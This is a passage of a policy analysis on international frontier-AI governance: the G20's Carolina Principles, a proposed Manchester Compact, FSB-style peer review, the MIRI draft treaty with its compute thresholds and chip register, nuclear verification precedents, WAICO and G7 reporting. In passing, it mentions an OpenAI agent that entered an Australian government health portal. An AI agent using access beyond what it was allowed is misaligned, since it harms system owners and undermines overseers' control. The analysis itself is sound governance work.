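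The companies at the meeting had a narrower view of what governments should regulate. TechRepublic reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, told the ministers to regulate actual harm and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone. A cap on training compute would fail this test because it is meant to prevent a harm that has not yet happened.

### Burnham's plan for 2027

Britain made a more ambitious proposal three weeks later, on 22 September, when Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Burnham, *PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" that would secure transparency, access and safe development, and to bring in other countries' initiatives, including Norway's. Hours earlier, in the same hall, Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein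 in what he calls superintelligence and had again dismissed worries about AI as a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

On 30 November Burnham gave more detail to a committee of senior MPs. The UK AI Security Institute had just written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. He responded with four principles, which appear in the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) and in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

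1. Control. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Transparency. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. Public benefit. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

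Burnham wants the G20 to turn these into a "Manchester Compact", with the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 as the target. No draft exists, so nobody can yet say whether the compact would be binding, which developers it would cover or what would happen to a country that broke it.

The third principle is the most relevant to a verification agreement. Burnham told the MPs that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", which would let them watch a model during training and internal use. The Downing Street announcement left this out. Both versions concern whether a company is managing its risks. An arms control agreement also has to establish whether a government is telling the truth about the companies and military programmes under its authority, and Burnham has not proposed a way to do that.

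He has also not said who would choose the experts or receive their reports. Britain's experience suggests that this will be contentious. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK AI Security Institute. According to an account on the Armenian site Mitk, this was because the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to US systems. If this is correct, a developer willing to admit foreign evaluators may be unable to do so because its own government objects. An agreement would therefore have to oblige the government to allow access, as well as ask the company to grant it.

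| | Carolina Principles | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Agreed by ministers in September 2026, not binding | Proposed for November 2027, legal form unknown |
| Subject | Emerging technologies in general | Mainly frontier AI |
| New rules | Only for gaps in existing law | Common global principles and standards |
| Independent checks | None | Experts who check how developers manage risk |
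| Who carries it out | Each government, through its own policies | Each government at home, judging by Burnham's UN speech |

The last row shows where the two approaches overlap. Britain could present its standards as performance-based, as the Carolina Principles favour, and let each country decide how to apply them. The Americans might accept that for transparency but would find it harder to accept for verification, since governments would learn very little from checks that other governments design for their own companies.

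### Miami and the timetable

The G20's leaders had decided nothing about either approach by 4 December 2026, because the Miami summit had not yet taken place. Trump is due to host it at his golf resort in Doral on 14 and 15 December and to hand the G20 presidency to Burnham. The ministers in Chapel Hill expected the leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles formally at the summit. If they do, Britain will begin its presidency with a new agreement in favour of existing regulators.

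Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (4 December), a Greek account of Politico's reporting on the British preparations, suggests that the Miami summit will do little for the compact. Officials expect no separate session on technology and think the war in Ukraine will dominate. British negotiators plan to raise the four principles in private, and the UK AI Security Institute intends to publish proposed technical standards beforehand. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, expects the detailed talks to wait until 2027 and the meetings up to March to settle what the leaders will try to agree.

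Burnham told the MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, according to Enikos, but he hopes to finish the compact that same month. If the compute used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will have roughly quadrupled by then.

### What the G20 did after 2008

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the financial crisis. He told the General Assembly that countries had agreed principles and each then applied them at home "in a way that was right for them". In his view, this approach succeeded.

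The G20's initial response to the 2008 financial crisis was quick. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and G20 leaders met in Washington two months later. At a London summit chaired by Gordon Brown the following April, they pledged $1.1 trillion to support the world economy and created a new body to coordinate financial regulation. But governments did not keep every promise. In Washington the leaders had pledged not to raise new trade barriers for a year, yet by March 2009 the World Bank had found that 17 G20 members had taken measures that restricted trade.

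The leaders also had advantages that Burnham lacks. Banks had already failed, and governments everywhere were paying for it. The American government wanted common rules, partly because the crisis had started in its own housing market. Every finance ministry already had supervisors who could enter a bank and inspect its books. The worst harms from AI are still forecasts, the US government opposes international controls, and few countries have anyone who can examine a frontier model. Those that do have uneven resources. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American AI testing centre at about $10 million, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

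### The Financial Stability Board

In London, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group that the G7 countries had set up in 1999, and took in every G20 country. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, as well as EU institutions and international financial bodies. Some of these jurisdictions, such as Switzerland and Singapore, are financial centres outside the G20. The FSB has a small secretariat in Basel, and its members decide by consensus. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it from 2011 to 2018. According to Enikos, he was one of the people who impressed the importance of AI on Burnham.

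Its rule for the largest banks illustrates how it sets a standard:

1. In 2013 G20 leaders asked the FSB for a way to make sure that shareholders and creditors, and not taxpayers, would pay when a giant bank failed.
2. The FSB published a proposal in 2014, consulted the industry and studied the likely costs.
3. In November 2015 it issued the standard, and the leaders endorsed it. A bank on the FSB's list of globally important banks would need enough capital and loss-absorbing debt to equal 16% of its risk-weighted assets by 2019 and 18% by 2022. Banks from emerging economies, in practice Chinese ones, had until 2025 and 2028.
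4. National regulators wrote the requirement into their own rules and enforced it.
5. The FSB reviewed how members had applied it.

Only the fourth step created law. The FSB's charter imposes no legal obligations on its members, so no court can make a country write the rules. Where a country has written them, a bank that falls short answers to its national regulator.

The FSB relies instead on peer review. In a thematic review, members examine how each of them has handled one subject. In a country review, officials from other members study one country's system, question its regulators and publish recommendations. The Basel Committee, which writes the main international standards for bank capital, runs similar reviews and awards grades. In 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", which was embarrassing but carried no penalty.

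Members have also used their discretion in ways that mattered. The Basel liquidity standard applies to large international banks, and in 2019 American regulators freed many medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from their domestic version of it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 when depositors tried to withdraw their money faster than it could raise cash. The United States had not broken the international standard, which shows that members have wide discretion to act in "a way that was right for them".

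Credit Suisse, which was on the FSB's list, failed the same month. Its regulators had a plan for winding it down that followed the international standards. The Swiss government instead arranged an emergency takeover by the rival bank UBS, with public guarantees. Years of preparation gave the authorities more options and information, but the government still made its own decision when the bank failed.

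Even so, the largest banks hold far more capital than they did in 2008, and regulators know more about each other's banks. Burnham's claim that the approach worked is therefore broadly fair for finance, though the approach took much longer than his speech implied. The rule for the largest banks came into full effect more than 13 years after Lehman failed, and the deadline for Chinese banks has not yet passed.

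### What an AI equivalent could check

An AI version of the FSB could use the same process without a treaty. Reviewers from several countries could check whether a member had adopted the agreed standards and whether its AI institute had the staff, legal powers and access to apply them. They could also record how many frontier models the institute had tested before release and how long the testers had with each.

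It could also compare incident reports. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal, for example, authorities in two countries had an interest in the facts. If developers had to report such incidents both at home and wherever the damage occurred, reviewers could match the two sets of records. A report that appeared in only one country's records would suggest that someone was hiding an incident or that a regulator was failing to collect reports.

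The crisis management group is the more promising idea to borrow. For each bank on the FSB's list, the home country's regulator regularly brings together regulators from the main countries where the bank operates. They share confidential information and plan for the bank's possible failure. The AI version would be a group for each leading developer. The American testing centre might chair OpenAI's group, with British, Japanese and European evaluators as members, and they could see test results that the company would not publish. Embedded experts of the kind Burnham suggested could report to such a group.

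But the groups would form among countries that already trusted each other. The United States would not invite Chinese officials to examine OpenAI, and China would be just as reluctant to let American officials examine DeepSeek. The arrangement would therefore help allies the most and the United States and China the least, even though the suspicion between those two governments makes verification necessary.

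Peer review would do little to enforce a compute cap either. Like the IAIO's evaluators, the reviewers would see only what the national regulator had done, and a government hiding a military training run would leave it out of the records. Country reviews are also slow. At three a year, covering all 21 G20 members would take seven years, so an AI board would have to rely on thematic reviews and frequent reporting.

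The longer deadline for Chinese banks may be worth copying in part. A country with a young AI institute could have extra time to start testing models or collecting incident reports. But a cap would have to bind every country at once, because the United States would be unlikely to stop its large training runs while China continued for another six years.

### A coalition of the willing

Some people in the British discussions doubt that all the members will agree. According to Enikos, one senior figure told Politico that Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing", the name used by the countries planning support for Ukraine. Another said that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. The Ukraine coalition is also a cautionary example, since it has spent almost two years planning a postwar security force that does not yet exist.

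A coalition could draw its first members from the governments that had backed earlier calls for action. At least eight of the 19 countries in the G20 (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) had signed either the September call for control of frontier AI or November's Paris declaration. The president of the European Commission had also signed the September text. These governments could agree to admit each other's evaluators, pool incident reports and apply one standard to any developer that sells to their citizens. The European Union's AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market so that it can evaluate them.

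The plan that Enikos describes is more cautious. In the first stage, countries would agree on standards, many of them already in development, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second stage would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which officials expect the United States, China or both to resist. The self-supervision in the first stage cannot satisfy Burnham's third principle, which requires the experts to be independent of the developers.

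Even the first stage may take longer than Britain has. Andrew Strait, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute until August, told Politico that full standards would take years to develop. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thinks the four principles need a lot of work, and one Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. According to another of Politico's sources, Burnham's team put the principles together over the weekend before he presented them, but Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned Burnham, notes that his committee had published many of them two weeks earlier (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

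American pressure could also divide the coalition. Mitk reports that Burnham's government wants more international cooperation but fears that signing formal agreements now would alienate the White House. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the EU might push Britain aside if they could. Britain can probably keep its influence in Washington or lead a group that acts without Washington, but it will struggle to do both for a year. Burnham told The Economist that bringing the United States and China together on supervising AI "feels challenging", though he thought Britain had to aim for it.

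Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), argues that Britain could gain leverage if it massively expanded its data centres and made more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A coalition that owned more of the world's compute would have more that it could inspect or withhold. For now, the largest training runs take place mainly in the United States and China. A coalition could refuse to let its citizens use the resulting models, but it could not check how much compute went into them unless the developer and its government agreed to show the records.

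## A treaty led by the United States and China

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and no agreement can limit it without them. Some proposals therefore start with a deal between the two governments and add other countries later. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. To remain effective, a deal between the two would have to extend to other countries before then.

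### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The two governments have so far agreed only to discuss AI and to warn each other of incidents. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they did so again in September 2026, during trade consultations. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

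The United States and China describe their AI dialogue differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it.

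The definition of superintelligence would matter in a treaty. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while the MIRI researchers define artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban on superintelligence in MIRI's sense would not, by itself, cover any existing model.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI, but there seem to have been no public reports of a separate session by 4 December.

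The Shenzhen meeting produced little in writing. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

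The incident channel may be useful sooner, but according to the Greek trade site InfoCom, the White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report such incidents. The two sides would also have to decide how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff. An AI agent that broke into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. A verification agreement could later use the same staff and reporting rules, but through the channel alone, each government would learn only what the other chose to disclose.

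### A council of two

The MIRI draft would open its coalition to every country but put the United States and China in charge (Article III). The two would form an Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General for four years. A Coalition Technical Body under the Director-General would track chips, check how members use them and oversee the controls on research. The Council could add members. It could also invite other countries to its debates and show them secret information, but they would have no vote. Only Council members would have to pay for the regular budget.

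The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The MIRI researchers say they modelled the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board can find a member in non-compliance by simple majority. The Council would also have to approve challenge inspections, so the United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection requires a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council.

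The researchers answer that the two governments would keep verifying each other independently, including through their intelligence agencies. The draft also provides for inspectors from both countries at every large permitted training run. This is a good answer for declared sites but a weaker one for a suspected secret site, where a government may need to get inside to confirm its intelligence.

The draft is better designed for speed because no parliament would have to ratify a new compute threshold. If a delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General could lower a threshold or extend the research restrictions immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either government could veto it.

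### Thresholds and the chip register

The draft sets these limits on training (Articles II and IV):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
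| Further training of an existing model | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP cap in the earlier example. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold. The coalition could not recall those with public weights, so the draft limits how much further anyone may train them.

Members could leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone could try to evade the limit by linking several small clusters, but under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work on the same job or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second.

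Each member would have to find all its larger clusters, move them to declared facilities and register them within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force (Article V). The register would list each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number. Members would update it every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

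The 120-day deadline is ambitious. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies that on the order of a million frontier chips could stay unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, they could complete about 34 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or more than 3,000 runs of 10^24. A stricter limit is harder to verify because fewer missing chips are enough to exceed it.

### Research, violators and outsiders

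The MIRI researchers would also restrict some AI research (Article VIII), because better algorithms would undermine the compute limits. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report a training run of that size. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

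The researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. This would catch someone who used a new algorithm in a monitored run but not someone who kept it for later. The research ban would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

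Members accused of a violation would first go through a dispute procedure (Article XI). If that failed, other members could take "Protective Actions" (Article XII), starting with diplomacy and sanctions and possibly escalating to disruption of the violator's AI development. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition, and would promise to help stop superintelligence projects in those countries, or at least not to obstruct those efforts.

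A treaty between willing states does not bind other countries, so it cannot legally authorise every measure against them. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and China could agree not to veto a resolution against a third country, but Russia, France or the United Kingdom could still veto it. The coalition would have a stronger legal case if it only withheld chips.

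If the violator were the United States or China, the consensus rule would prevent the Council from acting against it. The other government could impose sanctions, but its strongest threat would be to resume its own training. In this respect the agreement would resemble the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

### How Washington and Moscow checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without an international inspectorate. Each side gathered its own evidence about the other, and the two discussed problems in a joint commission.

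The United States and the Soviet Union created their first joint arms control commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972. It dealt with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and with the first agreement limiting long-range missiles. Its delegates met in private in Geneva. Both sides relied on satellites to check compliance and had promised not to obstruct each other's. When American crews covered missile silos with shelters during construction, the Soviet Union complained that it could not see the work, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

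The commission could not settle a dispute unless one side gave way. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added inspections. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, visited each other's sites to confirm the lists, and watched each other destroy a total of 2,692 missiles. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check large vehicles as they left. Inspections began less than seven months after the treaty was signed. The treaty also created a commission to deal with disagreements.

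Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile while covers hid their design. The two sides also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, through centres that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987 to reduce the risk of accidental war. The AI incident channel could develop in a similar way, first carrying warnings and later the declarations that a treaty requires.

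This system worked only while both governments wanted it. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied it, the commission failed to resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. It said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but the United States could no longer count the warheads on Russian missiles. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

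A breakdown like this would do more damage to an AI agreement. States can still use satellites to count missile silos after inspectors have left. They can also find large data centres this way, but they cannot tell what the chips inside are computing.

### Ways out of an agreement

A government that limits its own AI development will want to know when the limits end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO. The signatories have no technical means of stopping each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government might want to leave because it has changed its mind about the risks or because a country outside the agreement is catching up. Without a legal way out, it might refuse to sign, or sign and later break the agreement.

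Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most of them dealt only with how one state could leave. The options for AI include:

| Design | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| No exit clause | It is clear when the limits end: when every party agrees | States give up more of their freedom, and the limits could outlast the danger |
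| Fixed term, then a vote on renewal | Simple, with good precedents | Developers can prepare for the end date and lobby against renewal |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Each state can respond to a new threat | Other parties may dispute whether the withdrawal is legitimate |
| Approval by a council of experts | The decision can follow the evidence on risk | Governments may disagree with the experts about what counts as safe |

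Finke recommends that the cap last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead of a country that suddenly started building. About three quarters of the treaties in a sample of 86 require longer notice.

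Four months' notice would leave little time for diplomacy, and a withdrawal by the United States or China could undo the agreement. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, the treaty ended. In a larger AI agreement, the remaining members could keep the cap, but China would be unlikely to do so if the United States left. Both countries could spend the notice period gathering chips and data for a training run on the first day after it ended. A cap on training would not prevent this preparation, so the chip register would have to show whether a departing state was stockpiling chips.

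A state may also try to avoid serving a full notice period by suspending its withdrawal and resuming it later. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it resumed the withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI treaty could prevent this by restarting the full notice period whenever a state resumes a suspended withdrawal.

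### Whether two governments are enough

Negotiations between two or three governments can move quickly, but they don't always. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, after years of failed talks on a complete ban. It took effect that October. START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, took two governments nine years of intermittent negotiation.

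A two-state treaty suits the American position better than a UN agency does. Trump rejects "globalist regulation", but described the joint guardrails as being between "the two of us". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he portrayed the two countries as the only leading players. This is roughly true of frontier developers but not of the chip supply, and the chip register would depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, none of which would initially have a vote in the Council.

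The MIRI researchers expect the Council to admit countries with this kind of leverage, but under their rules every new member would gain a veto. The United States and China could instead let these countries vote on technical matters and decide those matters by majority. The Dutch and Japanese governments might reasonably ask for a vote in exchange for policing their exporters.

Mutual suspicion of spying is a harder problem. A nuclear inspector could count warheads without learning how to build one. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors reviewing a monitored run would see all its training code and data, which could teach them how to build a better model. The draft would forbid them from removing data or storage devices, but they could remember what they had read. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to the United States to believe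 that it can catch up. China would therefore have reason to learn from American code, and the United States would know this. Inspectors from third countries, or software that reports only whether a run obeyed the rules, could reduce the risk.

Domestic politics could also end the agreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Two weeks earlier, Trump's party had lost control of both chambers of Congress. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says Trump is now less able to deliver what he promises Xi. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

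The MIRI researchers accept that neither government is ready for their treaty, so they propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The dialogue and the incident channel would fit the first stage. Starting with these measures would give both countries' technical staff time to test inspection methods before their governments had to rely on them.

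Other countries could join later. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined START and its commission. More than 100 states joined the 1963 test ban, but France and China stayed out, partly because they saw it as a way to preserve the existing powers' advantage. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Countries left out of the first AI negotiations might also stay out, but they would find it harder to develop frontier AI alone because they would need imported chips. The United States and China could use that dependence to bring them in if the chip-producing countries had already joined.

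## China's World AI Cooperation Organization, the G7 and the network of AI institutes

The United States and China have agreed only to talk to each other about AI, but each already works with other countries in forums that the other does not belong to. China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States belongs to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and to an international network of government institutes that test AI models.

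*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN Scientific Panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement limited to the G7 or the network would therefore cover at most about 85% of that power, and one limited to WAICO at most about 25%.

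### WAICO's founding agreement

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China's state broadcaster. The ministry counted 38 founding members in November, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which did not name the latest addition.

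SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 signatories, of which 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but no member of the G7 or the European Union.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation was still being set up. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Unless a third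 country has ratified without publicity, WAICO does not yet legally exist.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO's functions are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, build members' capacity, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, support the UN's work on AI and cooperate with other organisations. None of these functions includes verification. The agreement also restricts WAICO to civilian AI, a limit shared by the Global Dialogue and the proposed IAIO.

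A Council of all the members will take the decisions. At least two thirds of them must attend. They seek consensus first, and if they fail, a proposal needs two thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. With only three members, two would have to attend and both would have to agree. (Magliveras says one vote would be enough in that case, but one is only half of two.)

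WAICO decides by majority, so China has no veto. This rule is better suited to judging a powerful member than the consensus rule in MIRI's draft treaty. But states accept a majority rule more easily in an organisation that cannot demand much of them. China might insist on a veto if WAICO's Council could send inspectors into Chinese data centres.

The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a working group on verification methods. Magliveras suggests it could also adopt binding principles without another treaty, but that seems doubtful. An international organisation can normally bind its members only if its founding agreement gives it that power, and the functions he lists do not include it. WAICO would probably need an amendment or a separate treaty to inspect data centres.

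WAICO's funding would also have to change. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, but companies and individuals can contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A training programme can reasonably accept money from an AI developer, but an inspectorate that did so would have trouble convincing anyone it was independent.

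The rule on leaving is more promising. A member must give at least a year's notice, compared with the four months Finke recommends for a compute cap. In an agreement on frontier AI, the extra eight months would give other members more time to negotiate with a departing state, but would also give that state more time to stockpile chips.

For now, the foreign ministry says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries. This could still help a future agreement, since most members have limited technological capabilities, according to SESEC, and a country needs a staffed regulator to keep a reliable chip register. But SESEC leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's standards together or simply adopt Chinese ones.

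### The G7's Évian summit

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Like the G20, it has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat and works by consensus.

France hosted the G7 leaders in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026. At a working lunch, the leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with invited executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. The leaders adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the summit's AI commitments mainly concerned children, such as making chatbots age-appropriate and acting together against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed how to secure supply chains and share information about incidents. None of the commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe would limit a training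 run or let anyone inspect one.

The following week, the United States did expand a coalition of its own, Pax Silica, but that coalition aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Japan and South Korea had signed at the launch, so the coalition now involves all five places where, according to Belfield, the key chip companies are located.

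The State Department also plans to fund a platform that records where chips come from and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will test it first, and other Pax Silica countries may follow. The platform is meant to help trade, but similar records could help inspectors learn who received chips. China would have reason to object if its rivals controlled those records, so a verification agreement would need a way for both sides to check them.

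### What companies disclose under the Hiroshima process

The G7's main contribution to AI governance is the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched during its G7 presidency in 2023. That October the G7 published a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights from theft. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme based on the code. It works in three steps:

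1. A developer that chooses to take part fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents, among other subjects.
2. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.
3. The developer updates its report, normally once a year.

About 20 organisations published reports in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. No Chinese developer took part. Every company answers the same questions, so outsiders can compare their practices and notice when an answer changes. A company may hesitate to publish false claims, since regulators or investors could take action against it.

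The scheme would be much less useful for enforcing a compute cap. The operator in the earlier example could answer the questionnaire honestly without mentioning its unexplained chip-hours, because the questions cover its policies, not what each chip did. A developer with something to hide can also decline to report.

Political support for the scheme may be weakening. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of its technology ministers, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention the process in their texts from Évian. A treaty could still reuse the questionnaire as part of a state's declaration, provided that inspectors had the right to check the answers.

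### The institutes' joint tests

The network of AI institutes has more experience examining models. It grew out of a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and began work that November in San Francisco. The founding members were institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

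In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and helping more countries take part. The members qualified their plans in every area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each institute decides what it shares.

The American institute was the network's first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK AI Security Institute became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the current names of the American and British institutes.

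The network ran its first joint test in 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, whether its answers stuck to the text it was given, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how the teams set up a test could change the results.

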